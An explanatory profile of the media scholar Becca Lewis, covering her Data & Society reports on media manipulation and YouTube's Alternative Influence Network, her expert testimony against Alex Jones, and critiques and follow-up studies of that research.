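# Becca Lewis: career and research on the online right and the politics of Silicon Valley

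## Who is Becca Lewis, and what posts has the career led through?

Becca Lewis is a communication scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how right-wing politics and digital media have shaped each other. Her early work, some of it published under the name Rebecca Lewis, examines the right-wing groups and political influencers who built online audiences in the late 2010s. Her later work covers the think tanks, writers and entrepreneurs who promoted right-wing ideas in and around Silicon Valley in the 1980s and 1990s, when the commercial internet was developing.

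Lewis is an assistant professor of comparative media studies and holds MIT's Old Dominion career development chair, according to *Becca Lewis*, a profile from the Clayman Institute, a Stanford center for gender research that once gave her a fellowship. MIT awards career development chairs to junior faculty for a limited term. MIT's catalog entry, *Comparative Media Studies/Writing*, also lists her as an assistant professor.

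She joined MIT in the fall of 2025, alongside the science journalist Angela Saini and the media sociologist Rebekah Larsen. She was then starting her first book, a process she called "scary, but exciting" in MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing's *New Faculty Bring Fresh Perspectives to Media, Technology, and Public Life*. According to the guest notes for This Is Hell!'s *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, a February 2025 interview, the book is about the rise of reactionary politics in Silicon Valley and online. Neither source gives its title, publisher or publication date.

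### From Oxford to Stanford

The start of Lewis's career is the least certain part. The Ink's *Is the internet inherently illiberal?*, a 2024 interview, introduces her as a "scholar and former tech journalist" but names no employer. The biographies from MIT, Stanford and Data & Society do not list journalism among her jobs, although MIT and the Clayman Institute say her writing has appeared in outlets including The Guardian and Business Insider. The Ink's description may refer only to those articles, or she may have held an earlier newsroom post.

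Lewis's career is better documented from her time at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for the social study of the internet. She took a master's degree in social science there and researched how political campaigns use information and digital media technologies. She then worked as a researcher at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Data & Society's *Becca Lewis* page lists publications from May 2017 to November 2018, including the two reports that established her reputation, one on political influencers on YouTube and one on media manipulation, which she wrote with the communication scholar Alice Marwick.

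Lewis kept working at Data & Society after moving to Stanford University for a doctorate in communication. Washington University's lecture-series biography, *Becca Lewis*, lists her as both a Stanford doctoral student and a Data & Society worker. Later in the degree, according to Tech Policy Press' *Becca Lewis*, she was a research affiliate of the institute and a graduate affiliate of the Center for Information Technology and Public Life at the University of North Carolina, where Marwick worked. Data & Society now lists her among its alumni.

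Lewis held two fellowships at Stanford. One was in the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, which studies how societies should control new technology. The other, at the Clayman Institute, a gender research center, supported the writing of the dissertation in 2023–24. Lewis is a historian of the internet, and the institute's focus on gender is relevant to that history because its central figure, the writer George Gilder, attacked feminism before taking up technology and capitalism.

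Lewis received a PhD from Stanford in September 2024, according to Speaking Out of Place's podcast page *'Genius' Entrepreneurs, Technofacists, and Phobic Misogynists*. Lewis then stayed in the same department as a postdoctoral scholar for about a year, until the MIT post began.

### Data & Society and its vocabulary

The technology scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society as an independent nonprofit. Washington University describes the nonprofit's field as "the social and cultural issues arising from data-centric technological development." These issues include what happens to workers when software manages them, and to news when a platform's ranking system determines who sees it.

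Data & Society published its reports free on its own website, along with short posts on current events, whereas a journal article can take a year or more to appear and often sits behind a paywall. This largely explains who read the reports, since reporters on deadline and platforms' policy staff could use such material. The institute's list of Lewis's work has two reports and four blog posts. In March 2018, weeks after the film *Black Panther* opened, Lewis and Kinjal Dave published a post on how the far right had co-opted its story. A month later the two of them and Caroline Jack wrote about chief executives' appeals to "viewpoint diversity."

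The subject matter also drew journalists and technology companies, because Lewis was writing about people who set out to exploit weak points in newsrooms and platforms. Stanford University calls the Data & Society papers "foundational studies in the field" in *Becca Lewis*, its biography of her as a graduate student. Such biographies are meant to present their subject well, so the phrase is not evidence that the findings are right. An institute can publish its own reports quickly because they don't go through a journal's peer review first, but much of the outside checking then happens after the press has already taken up the conclusions.

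Three terms recur throughout this work, and Lewis's use of them is more specific than everyday use.

*Reactionary* usually describes someone who wants to undo social change and return to an earlier order. Lewis applies it to people who share an opposition to feminism, social justice or left-wing politics, whatever else they disagree about. A libertarian, a religious traditionalist and a white nationalist hold incompatible views on government, God and race, but all three are reactionary in this sense if they join in opposing feminism. The word lets a researcher describe together people who cooperate while rejecting one another's labels, including some who would never call themselves right-wing. But because it groups people by what they oppose, it is a poor guide to how extreme any one of them is.

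*Disinformation* is false or misleading material that someone spreads in order to deceive. Researchers generally call it misinformation when the person spreading it believes it. The same story about a faked massacre can be disinformation from the person who invented it and misinformation from a frightened listener who forwards it. Disinformation is hard to identify because researchers can see what people post far more easily than what they believe.

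*Media manipulation* is a deliberate effort to get journalists, platforms or search engines to spread a message they would not otherwise carry. It need not involve a false statement. For example, a few hundred activists might post an agreed slogan until a platform's software lists it as a trend and a reporter writes about it. Even if the slogan is only an opinion and the report is accurate, the activists have gained coverage by making a small group look like a popular movement. The line between this and ordinary publicity is not sharp, since press officers also seek attention that a story would not earn by itself. The practice is not right-wing by definition. In July 2017 Lewis wrote a post on media manipulation outside the far right, though she rejected the label "alt-left" in it as a false equivalence.

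### The testimony against Alex Jones

In 2022 Lewis served as an expert witness in litigation against Alex Jones, founder of the Texas-based conspiracy outlet Infowars. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, Jones repeatedly told his audience that the massacre was a hoax and that the grieving parents were actors. Families of the victims sued him for defamation in Texas and Connecticut.

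Lewis's biographies differ on how many of these cases she took part in. According to the Clayman Institute and the faculty profile at MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, she testified in "the defamation lawsuit" brought by "the parents of a Sandy Hook shooting victim." Stanford University refers to "lawsuits" by parents of "victims," as does This Is Hell!

The singular fits the court record better. It exactly matches one 2022 trial, in which a jury in Austin heard the case of Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis, the parents of six-year-old Jesse Lewis, in July and August. The plural may come from the case's history, because the two parents first sued separately. Jones lost an appeal against Scarlett Lewis in the Texas Court of Appeals' *Jones v. Lewis* (2019) and another against Heslin in the same court's *Jones v. Heslin* (2020), each over a trial judge's pretrial order. By the court's *Jones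 v. Heslin* (2024), a single appeal covered both parents. That history could explain "lawsuits," but not "victims," since the two parents lost the same child.

The other 2022 trial, in Waterbury, Connecticut, involved a larger group of families. FOX61's *Counter-terrorism expert brought in for testimony* reported that the expert who explained there how organizations influence audiences on the internet was a counter-terrorism specialist. Becca Lewis therefore probably testified once, in Austin. This is an inference, because none of the biographies names the plaintiffs.

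They also don't record what the lawyers asked her to explain, but the state of the case narrows the possibilities. Judges in Texas and Connecticut had already found Jones liable by default because he had failed to respond to court orders and hand over documents, according to the Associated Press' *Psychiatrist says Sandy Hook parents fear for their lives* (2022), published during the trial. The Austin jurors therefore had to decide how much Jones owed, not whether he had defamed anyone. The parents were asking for $150 million, according to The Texas Tribune's *Parents of Sandy Hook shooting victim call for accountability* (2022).

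The amount depended partly on how much harm Jones had caused. Roy Lubit, a forensic psychiatrist hired by the parents, told the jury that both had a complex form of post-traumatic stress disorder and feared that a follower of Jones would kill them. Someone had fired guns at Heslin's home, and Scarlett Lewis slept with a gun, a knife and pepper spray at her bedside. Jones argued that nothing proved a link between him and the people who did such things. Explaining how a talk show claim spreads online and leads followers to threaten a bereaved parent is outside a psychiatrist's expertise, but it suits a scholar of disinformation and far-right media. Becca Lewis's evidence probably addressed that question.

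The jury awarded the parents $4.1 million in compensatory damages, which pay for harm, and $45.2 million in exemplary damages, which punish. With interest, the final judgment came to $49.9 million. On August 21, 2026, the Third Court of Appeals in Austin cut the exemplary damages to $1.5 million. Casady (2026) explains why in *Trial Court's Post-Verdict Error Triggers Major Reduction in Damages for Alex Jones*. Texas law caps exemplary damages at $750,000 for each plaintiff in a case like this one. After the verdict, the trial judge let the parents add an allegation of injury to a disabled person, which would have lifted the cap. But the jury had never considered the elements of that allegation, and Jones had no chance to answer it at trial.

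The appeals court did not change the compensatory award, which rested on proof of harm and was therefore the part of the judgment to which evidence about Jones's audience was most relevant. The parents are now due about $6 million in total, according to *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones* (Vertuno, 2026). As of that August, Jones had paid nothing and planned to take the case to the Texas Supreme Court. The ruling does not affect the $1.25 billion judgment against him in Connecticut.

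### The turn to the 1980s and 1990s

By the time of the trial, Lewis was known as an expert on the online media of the day. Her later dissertation covers an earlier period, and institutions' descriptions of her reflect the change. While she was a doctoral student, Tech Policy Press described her as researching online political communities and the social media platforms they use. MIT describes her as a scholar who examines "the rise of right-wing politics in Silicon Valley and online," which makes the industry itself part of her subject. Her focus shifted during the doctorate. Days after submitting the dissertation, she told The Ink that her research had focused on the 1980s and 1990s for the past few years.

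Asked in that interview why people still struggle to understand what platforms are and how much power they have, Lewis traced the problem to the older period. Even then, she said, Silicon Valley businessmen were "deeply enmeshed" with right-wing and far-right media producers. There were no YouTube personalities yet, but there were think tanks that started magazines and radio stations, took up the World Wide Web early and argued that technology entrepreneurs should control telecommunications systems. On this account, the influencers she had studied at Data & Society joined an alliance that was already decades old. She made a similar case in November 2024 on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, which The Nation (2024) carried, in an episode billed as being about a right-wing project to shape the internet whose effects persist.

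Lewis also told The Ink that the groups in her research were excited about the internet and its possibilities. She wanted to correct a common picture of conservatives as people who look to the past and distrust new technology, and said "nothing could be further from the truth." She told This Is Hell! that some of the ideas circulating around the industry were worked-out ideologies that "explicitly reject feminism and racial equality" and hold that strong individual men should run things.

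These remarks date from the end of the research and mix Lewis's findings with her reasons for doing it. She gave something closer to a motive when she arrived at MIT. She told MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing that Americans in the 1990s were still debating whether the spread of information online should be wholly commercial or whether there should be a "public lane on the information highway." The commercial side won. Lewis studies the debate because that outcome was not inevitable and because she wants to know what an internet built around the public interest would have looked like.

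## What did the work with Alice Marwick and other co-authors show?

Alice Marwick studies the social effects of digital technology. In 2017 she was a fellow at Data & Society and led its Media Manipulation project, where Lewis was a research analyst, according to the author note on their article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. That fall Marwick became an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where she co-founded the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life. Data & Society (2024) announced in September 2024 that she would return as its director of research. She still holds a research post in North Carolina.

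### The 2017 report

Marwick and Lewis published their main joint work, *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017), about six months after Donald Trump won the presidency, when some of his online supporters were boasting that their memes had put him in the White House. The two researchers set that boast aside and asked how a message gets from an obscure forum into the national news. They concluded that far-right groups with incompatible beliefs had learned to share tactics, and that news organizations short of money and staff kept giving them coverage.

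Some of the manipulators Marwick and Lewis describe were trolls from 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users posted offensive material to provoke outsiders. Others were white nationalists who had adopted the newer name "alt-right," men's rights activists, or conspiracy theorists such as Alex Jones. Politicians and partisan websites like Breitbart spread their claims further. Of these, Trump mattered most, because a rumor became news once a presidential candidate repeated it. Marwick and Lewis call all of these groups "far-right" but acknowledge that many of the people in them reject the term.

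They trace the habit of working together to Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Leaked chat logs showed that some 4chan users had planned the campaign to draw in gamers, journalists, men's rights activists and conservative commentators. Such alliances formed and dissolved quickly.

Marwick and Lewis found that ideology motivated many of these people, but that money and status also mattered, often to the same person. Teenagers in Macedonia ran fake American news sites because pro-Trump stories earned more from advertising than pro-Clinton ones. Two men behind another site made more than $40,000 a month. On anonymous forums, users gained status by fooling a newspaper, and some just enjoyed the victim's distress. These mixed motives make countermeasures difficult, because cutting off advertising revenue might stop the Macedonians but would not stop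 a committed neo-Nazi.

The report gives concrete examples of how propaganda was made and spread. On the politics board of 8chan, a 4chan offshoot, users edited one another's propaganda. When one posted a wordy flowchart about liberal inconsistency, another advised making it short and funny. The neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer released dozens of captioned images at a time, some of them mild enough for a relative to share on Facebook. Hashtags worked faster than images. After four Chicago teenagers filmed themselves torturing a disabled man, the blogger Mike Cernovich and his live-video audience invented #BLMKidnapping to blame Black Lives Matter. Police rejected the connection, but users posted the hashtag 480,000 times in a day, and most mainstream stories about the crime mentioned the theory.

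Marwick and Lewis also describe a slower method, "trading up the chain," a phrase they borrow from a marketer who described the method in 2012. The manipulator gives a story to a small outlet that has no time to check it, and larger outlets then report what the small one published. In November 2015 Andrew Anglin, the Daily Stormer's founder, told readers to create Facebook pages for imaginary White Student Unions and alert local media. Local outlets ran the story, and *USA Today* repeated it without skepticism. When an anonymous writer exposed the hoax, *The Washington Post* and others covered the controversy, which also helped Anglin by putting his site's name in front of more readers.

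Newsrooms fell for this partly because local papers had lost advertising to Google and Facebook, and some of their new owners had cut reporters to raise short-term profits. Editors could also see which articles drew clicks, and reporters took story ideas from whatever was trending on Twitter. Public trust was also low. In a Gallup poll from September 2016, 32% of Americans, and only 14% of Republicans, trusted the mass media to report fully, accurately and fairly.

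### Pizzagate, from the forum up

The report's most serious case is Pizzagate, the false theory that Hillary Clinton and her associates ran a child sex ring from a Washington restaurant. In the last weeks of the 2016 campaign, rumors tying Clinton to child abuse were circulating on 4chan and among extremists on Twitter and Facebook. Sites that imitated news outlets turned the rumors into articles, which drew hundreds of thousands of shares, reactions and comments. Then 4chan users searched the hacked emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, which WikiLeaks had published. They found him discussing a fundraiser with the owner of a pizzeria, Comet Ping Pong, and decided that the messages contained clues.

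Automated accounts, and people posting like them, pushed the theory on Twitter until it looked like a popular cause. Jones promoted it too. The restaurant's owner and staff received death threats, and on December 4 a man fired an assault rifle inside the restaurant, injuring nobody. He said he had come to investigate after reading articles about the theory and listening to Jones. Marwick and Lewis argue that national coverage of the shooting spread the theory, while its dismissive tone left believers feeling ignored. Some believers were still protesting outside the White House the following March.

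Pizzagate is strong evidence that a forum rumor can put people in danger, but weaker evidence that the mainstream press is easy to manipulate, because once there was a gunman, no responsible editor could have left the story out. The White Student Union hoax is much better evidence of that. Marwick and Lewis are also careless with the details of Pizzagate, which matters in a report about how a story moves from one place to the next. In their introduction, they credit 8chan with the discovery, put the pizzeria in Maryland and date the email release to early October. In their case study, they credit 4chan, put the pizzeria in Washington and say the emails appeared after the fake news stories of late October and early November.

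### What kind of evidence is this?

Marwick and Lewis worked from forum posts, press reports and existing scholarship, and added four case studies. Most of their numbers come from other researchers. They give no rule for choosing the cases, and all four ended in national coverage. They mention that some memes "sink without a trace" but do not count them, so a reader cannot tell how often manipulation succeeds.

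Forum posts are also limited as evidence of belief. An anonymous user who praises Hitler may mean it or may be trying to shock, and Marwick and Lewis accept that an outsider often cannot tell which. Most of these users also cannot be identified. Marwick and Lewis write that the effect on the 2016 election is impossible to measure, but they suggest that far-right messages "may have had a significant effect on agenda-setting," meaning which topics the press treated as important. Their four cases can illustrate this hypothesis but not test it.

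### The rival account in *Network Propaganda*

A year later, Benkler, Faris and Roberts (2018), researchers associated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, tried to measure what Marwick and Lewis had described. In *Network Propaganda*, they analyzed about two million stories from the election campaign and another 1.9 million from Trump's first year in office, according to The American Prospect (2019). They mapped which outlets linked to one another and whose stories people shared on Twitter and Facebook.

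On the map, outlets from the center-right to the far left formed one connected system, in which organizations with professional standards were likely to correct a false story. Right-wing outlets formed a separate cluster around Fox News and Breitbart, where a false story that suited the audience did its publisher little harm. Benkler and colleagues conclude that this cluster, more than trolls, Russian agents or Facebook's software, was the main source of political disinformation.

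They praise Marwick and Lewis's documentation but side with scholars who doubted that online activists were so important. They also attribute to this line of work the claim that far-right memes altered the election, which overstates what Marwick and Lewis wrote. The 2017 report cites the same skeptical scholars and does not claim that the forums swung the result.

The sharper disagreement concerns Pizzagate, which Benkler and colleagues retraced using timestamps. In their data, the first post to link the word "pizza" in Podesta's emails to child abuse appeared on the discussion site Reddit on November 3, 2016. Cassandra Fairbanks, then a reporter for the Russian outlet Sputnik, gathered such posts into an article the same day. By the next morning, Jones's Infowars had combined the pizza story with a related one about an "occult" dinner invitation, and the Drudge Report, a widely read conservative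 news site, had linked to Infowars. At 11:50 a.m., the Fox News host Sean Hannity tweeted the occult story.

So the occult story did get from a forum to a famous broadcaster, in about a day. But Pizzagate itself stalled after Infowars, according to Benkler and colleagues. They add that Fox News had already run insinuations about the Clintons and pedophilia in May 2016, and that those stories reached far more people than anything from Reddit. On this evidence, the forums produced a lurid version of insinuations that established right-wing media had been broadcasting for months.

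The two accounts do agree that fringe material depends on larger outlets to carry it. In a 2018 interview with The Monkey Cage, *Blame Fox, not Facebook, for fake news*, Benkler gave the example of "globalist," which he said started as a term of abuse on antisemitic white supremacist sites before Breitbart and then Fox brought it to a general audience. Marwick and Lewis also cite an early version of the Harvard research, and Benkler and his colleagues thank participants in a 2017 Data & Society workshop for their criticism.

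Marwick and Lewis differ from Benkler and colleagues on how much the fringe contributed and on who should change. Marwick and Lewis put much of the responsibility on mainstream newsrooms that chase clicks. Benkler and colleagues spend a chapter criticizing those newsrooms but blame right-wing outlets far more. They also doubt that silencing extremist forums would do enough good to justify giving platforms more power to censor. Their evidence on the fringe's importance is better, because nearly four million stories are a sounder basis for judging it than four chosen cases. Neither method shows whom the stories persuaded. The 2017 report does a good job of showing how people on a message board draft, test and improve propaganda, which a map of links cannot show.

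### Harassment and "drama" on YouTube

Marwick and Lewis both returned to the question of how a crowd turns on one person, as had happened in Gamergate. Marwick (2021) defines networked harassment as the harassment of an individual by a group connected through social media. Her qualitative study explains it as a way of enforcing a moral code. Carrigan (2021), in *The sociology of networked harassment*, describes a sequence in which someone accuses the target of violating a norm, an amplifier spreads the accusation, and loosely connected people attack.

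The moral accusation lets participants think well of themselves. Marwick's *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* gives the example of a person who claims to oppose the feminist critic Anita Sarkeesian because she is a liar, not because she is a feminist. Each participant may send a single angry message and see it as deserved criticism, while the target receives thousands.

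In *We Dissect Stupidity and Respond to It*, published in *American Behavioral Scientist* in 2021, Lewis, Marwick and Partin applied this thinking to YouTube "response videos," in which one creator rebuts another's video. The format was popular with political creators, a group Lewis had mapped in 2018 as the Alternative Influence Network. Creators often presented these videos as debate, but the people they answered described them as the start of an attack by the creator's audience. The researchers did a qualitative content analysis of how the videos made their case and concluded that the genre's conventions help drive harassment campaigns.

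That finding exposes a gap in platform rules. A moderator who reviews one video at a time may find no threat or slur, and so no violation, even if viewers go on to flood the target with abuse. Close reading can show how a response video invites hostility, but not how many such videos lead to harassment or how much abuse the target would have received anyway.

With Angèle Christin, a communication professor at Stanford, Lewis studied a less political group of YouTubers, those who make videos about other YouTubers' feuds and scandals. *The Drama of Metrics*, their 2021 article in *Social Media + Society*, examines what view and subscriber counts mean to these creators. The counts represented both income and rank, and sometimes became entertainment in themselves. Creators also found ways to distance themselves from the numbers, even though their business depends on them.

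A companion article in *New Media & Society* used the same "drama" scene to study "cancel culture" and efforts to hold online celebrities accountable. In *Platform Drama*, a 2023 Stanford Cyber Policy Center talk on this research, Lewis described these disputes as part of a long history of ethical negotiation in popular media. The drama studies are a useful check on the political ones because public quarrels bring money and status on YouTube even when nobody involved is promoting an ideology. Conflict on the site is therefore not by itself a sign of far-right organizing.

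### Later research and political pressure

The 2017 report ended with open questions, including the extent of right-wing radicalization and how it compared with other kinds. It described "red-pilling," the forums' word for conversion, mostly from the recruiters' perspective. Marwick is now finishing a book about the converts and how they come to adopt far-right ideas.

Disinformation research has become a political target. A House Judiciary Committee investigation accused government agencies, technology companies and researchers of working together to illegally suppress conservative speech (Michigan Public, 2024). In May 2023 America First Legal, Stephen Miller's conservative legal group, sued over two projects that had tracked rumors about the 2020 election and COVID-19 vaccines. The defendants in *Hines v. Stamos* were Stanford University, two members of its Internet Observatory, a University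 of Washington professor, the analysis firm Graphika and an Atlantic Council laboratory. Lewis was a Stanford doctoral student at the time, but the plaintiffs did not sue her, Marwick or Data & Society.

A federal judge dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, Renée DiResta (2026), writing as one of the defendants, quotes the ruling's finding that discovery had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the projects coerced platforms into censoring the plaintiffs. By her account, a former Trump official "traded his theory up the chain," from a blog to well-known journalists and then to Congress. The 2017 report describes the same technique in the same words. True stories can also spread this way, so the route alone would not discredit the theory, and the lack of evidence after discovery is a much stronger reason to doubt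 it.

DiResta also writes that she lost her job and that Stanford closed the Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. The Observatory's director, Jeff Hancock, told Scientific American that fear of litigation or congressional investigation had played no part in an earlier decision to end its rapid-response work on misinformation. He pointed instead to difficulty raising money.

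Another case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned the government's own contacts with platforms. The Supreme Court reversed an injunction against federal agencies in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to seek it, and the Trump administration settled by consent decree in March 2026. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presents the settlement as a defense against "the Biden Administration's censorship regime." But DiResta (2026) points out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that no court found that such a regime existed. The decree disclaims any admission and protects only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms from threats by three federal bodies.

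Researchers who are not US citizens have also had to worry about their immigration status. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation, according to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued. On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked enforcement, as Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*. He found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment, but his order is temporary.

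## What did Lewis find about political influencers on YouTube, and has it held up?

The 2017 report dealt largely with anonymous message board users. In *Alternative Influence* (2018), Lewis studied talk show hosts, academics and video bloggers who had built political audiences on YouTube. She argued that about 65 of them, from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists, formed a network because they kept appearing on one another's shows. She called it the Alternative Influence Network (AIN) and concluded that it gave viewers an easy path from ordinary conservative commentary to white nationalism.

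### How Lewis mapped the network

YouTube publishes no data on which guests appear in videos, so Lewis collected it by hand. She started with "a handful of well-known conservative personalities," according to Newton's Verge article *How white supremacists are thriving on YouTube*. The report does not list them, but Lewis said in the NPR interview *Alternative Influence* (WFAE) that one of the first YouTubers she found was Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at Alex Jones's Infowars.

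For each channel, Lewis went through the video titles, and sometimes the videos themselves, to see who had been a guest between January 1, 2017 and April 1, 2018. If a guest also had a channel, she did the same there, a method called snowball sampling. She found about 65 influencers on 81 channels, with audiences ranging from about 10,000 subscribers to 2.5 million for the podcast host Joe Rogan. She watched hundreds of hours of their videos and analyzed the transcripts of two channels in depth. She then drew a graph with a line between any two people who had appeared in a video together.

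Snowball sampling is a sensible way to study a group that has no membership list, but it limits what the graph can prove. People got onto the graph by appearing with someone already on it, so it was bound to look well connected. Lewis also gives no rule for leaving a guest out. Most of the comedians, athletes and scientists Rogan interviews are not on the graph, so she must have used her own judgment about who belonged. She calls the data "illustrative, not comprehensive."

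### From Dave Rubin to Millennial Woes

One chain in the report begins with Dave Rubin, a comedian turned talk show host who had more than 750,000 subscribers and called himself a "classical liberal." Rubin interviewed Carl Benjamin, a British YouTuber known as Sargon of Akkad, who had become popular by attacking feminists during Gamergate. Benjamin appeared several times on the channel of Colin Robertson, a Scottish white nationalist who called himself Millennial Woes.

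Benjamin said he did not accept white nationalist ideas. In January 2018 he debated race with Richard Spencer, who popularized the term "alt-right," in a live video that was briefly the top trending one on YouTube. But he was friendly with Robertson, telling him that they had "similar objectives" and "the same enemies," by which he meant "social justice warriors," a term of abuse for progressive activists. That conversation is better evidence for Lewis's argument than any line on the graph, because it shows two people with different beliefs agreeing on whom they opposed.

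The chain is less convincing as a route for viewers. Benjamin was the guest on Robertson's channel, so the people most likely to see those videos were already watching Robertson. A Rubin fan would have had to look up Benjamin and then follow him to Robertson's channel. Lewis's graph does not distinguish hosts from guests, so it does not show whose audience heard whom.

The report contains better examples of exposure. Benjamin hosted Jared Taylor, the white nationalist founder of *American Renaissance* magazine, on his own channel. In November 2017, Rubin himself interviewed Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host, who told him that racial differences in IQ were genetic and that the brains of black and white men were different sizes. Rubin asked follow-up questions but did not challenge the claims, and he posted links supplied by Molyneux's team under the video.

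### Four marketing techniques

Lewis explains the network's appeal by comparing it to influencer marketing. A beauty vlogger wins followers' trust by seeming open and ordinary, then recommends a product. Lewis argues that political influencers win trust in the same way, then promote an ideology. She describes four techniques they use.

*Ideological testimonials* are conversion stories. Rubin often told viewers that he began to leave the left in 2014, after watching the actor Ben Affleck call the philosopher Sam Harris's comments on Islam racist. A vlogger known as Blonde in the Belly of the Beast described a "red pill journey" that began with her impressions of black students at her high school and ended, she said, with her eating better and exercising. Such stories are hard to fact-check because they present political claims as personal experience.

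*Political self-branding* makes an ideology look like an attractive way to live. Ayla Stewart, whose channel was called Wife with a Purpose, presented herself as a homeschooling mother of six and used the hashtag #WhiteCulture. Marcus Follin, a Swedish white nationalist, mixed politics with bodybuilding advice and Norse mythology.

*Search engine optimization* means choosing titles and keywords that push a video up the search results. When Lewis searched YouTube for "social justice" in June 2018, all the top ten videos attacked it. The top result came from PragerU, a conservative media nonprofit. This was one search on one day, but other researchers had found similar results for "Gamergate" and "refugees" in 2016, and so did Lewis when she repeated those searches.

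*Strategic controversy* means using a public fight to attract an audience. Jordan Peterson, a psychology professor at the University of Toronto, became famous in 2016 for opposing a Canadian bill on gender identity. He later said he had "figured out how to monetize social justice warriors." By the time of Lewis's report, his channel had more than a million subscribers.

These techniques are not specific to the right, as the "drama" channels that Lewis later studied with Christin also show. She criticized YouTube for paying for them regardless of the message. The company shared advertising revenue with successful channels and took a cut of Super Chat, which lets viewers pay to highlight their comments during a live broadcast. BuzzFeed News had counted about $4,000 in such payments on each of two far-right videos.

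Lewis wanted YouTube to reconsider who could earn money on the site and to reject white supremacist content even when it contained no slurs. Her most specific proposal concerned the plaques YouTube awards at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million subscribers. YouTube already checked channels for copyright and guideline violations at those points, and Lewis asked it to also review whom they hosted and what the guests said. Newton expected YouTube to reject her broader call to police videos according to explicit values, on the grounds that this could not work at its scale, but he thought the company could take smaller steps, such as withholding plaques from some creators. Lewis told NPR that cutting off advertising had limits because creators with large followings could send fans to fundraising sites.

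### Is a guest appearance an endorsement?

Rubin and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro objected to being on the graph. They argued that "reactionary" did not describe them, or that Lewis was discrediting them by association. Rubin had long said that hosting people did not mean endorsing them, and that bad ideas lose when an audience can examine them. His public challenge prompted Ezra Klein to defend the grouping in a Vox essay. *What the Haters Hate* (2018), a post on the blog Putanumonit, attacked Klein for how he decided who belonged together.

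In a note beside the graph, Lewis acknowledges that collaborations "can sometimes consist of debates and disagreements" but says they "more frequently indicate social ties, endorsements, and advertisements for other influencers." She gives no count to support "more frequently." She could have sorted the appearances into friendly interviews, neutral interviews and arguments, but the graph shows them all the same way. It therefore includes Steven Bonnell, a left-leaning streamer known as Destiny who made his name partly by arguing with right-wing YouTubers. He fits poorly in a network that Lewis defines by its opposition to left-wing politics.

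International Policy Digest made a different criticism, that the path between any two people in a highly connected network is short, so the two steps from Rubin to Robertson, a white nationalist, mean little. The criticism is a good one, and Lewis could have answered it by also counting the steps from Rubin to prominent left-wing hosts. If those paths were just as short, the distance to Robertson would not be evidence of Rubin's politics.

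These objections show that the graph should not be read as a list of extremists, but Lewis did not intend it as one. The Daily Beast's *Inside YouTube's Far-Right Radicalization Factory* reported at the time that not everyone in the network expressed far-right views. The same objections are weaker against her argument about uncritical hosting. Rubin may have disagreed with everything Molyneux said about race, but he was a friendly host, and his viewers still heard Molyneux's views without a rebuttal.

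### What can the method show?

Lewis's method gives good evidence that the network existed, in the sense that these people appeared together often and across ideological lines. It doesn't show where the network ended or whether it was unusually dense.

Lewis's report gives partial evidence that the network exposed viewers to more extreme views. Anyone who watched Rubin's interview with Molyneux heard a case for scientific racism. But Lewis had no viewing records, so she could not say how many people went on from Rubin's channel to Molyneux's, or from there to more extreme content.

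Lewis's method cannot show that the network changed what viewers believed. She quotes a commenter who had never heard of Molyneux, found him "extremely intelligent" and planned to subscribe. One such comment shows that viewers could be influenced this way, but not how often they were. Lewis writes that it "would take more empirical research" to know how far such appearances radicalize viewers, yet she states flatly in the executive summary that the network "facilitates radicalization."

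She also argues that audiences can radicalize the people they watch. Her example is the conservative vlogger Blaire White, who conceded in a first video, in December 2015, that men have some advantages. The next month, White's viewers asked for a video with Benjamin. White answered them and a week later posted "Feminism Is Pointless." The timing fits Lewis's explanation, although White may simply have been growing more confident.

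### Did viewers move toward the extreme?

The first large test came a year later. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted 281 of the channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web," podcasters and academics who included Peterson and Rubin; the "alt-lite," nationalists who deny being white supremacists; and the openly racist alt-right. The other 68 belonged to ordinary media outlets. Some of the starting channels came from Lewis's report, so the study tested her idea partly on channels she had chosen.

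The researchers identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups of channels and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who fit that description in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% had done so, or more than 60,000 people, compared with about 5% of those who had started on media channels. Roughly 40% of the alt-right's commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels, while the share who had come from media channels never exceeded 6%.

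This is evidence of movement in the direction Lewis described, though a comment is only a rough sign of belief. The researchers read 900 comments and found five that criticized the video, which suggests that most commenters approved, but not that they had changed their minds. The researchers write that their work offers "little insight" into why people moved.

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on viewers being converted. They argue that people with far-right sympathies already existed but had little to watch, and that they switched to channels that suited them better when cheap video production and YouTube's advertising money brought in more creators. In a blog post on their working paper, Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes their central claim that "the audience already existed" and accepts that they had raised a key issue.

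The comment data are consistent with this explanation. Alt-right channels posted relatively little before 2016, so someone who already held alt-right views in 2013 might well have commented only on milder videos at first and appeared to "migrate" later. Munger and Phillips also tracked the supply and viewership of right-wing videos over time, and found that far-right viewing peaked in 2017. A shrinking audience can still include converts, but it is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that keeps producing more extremists.

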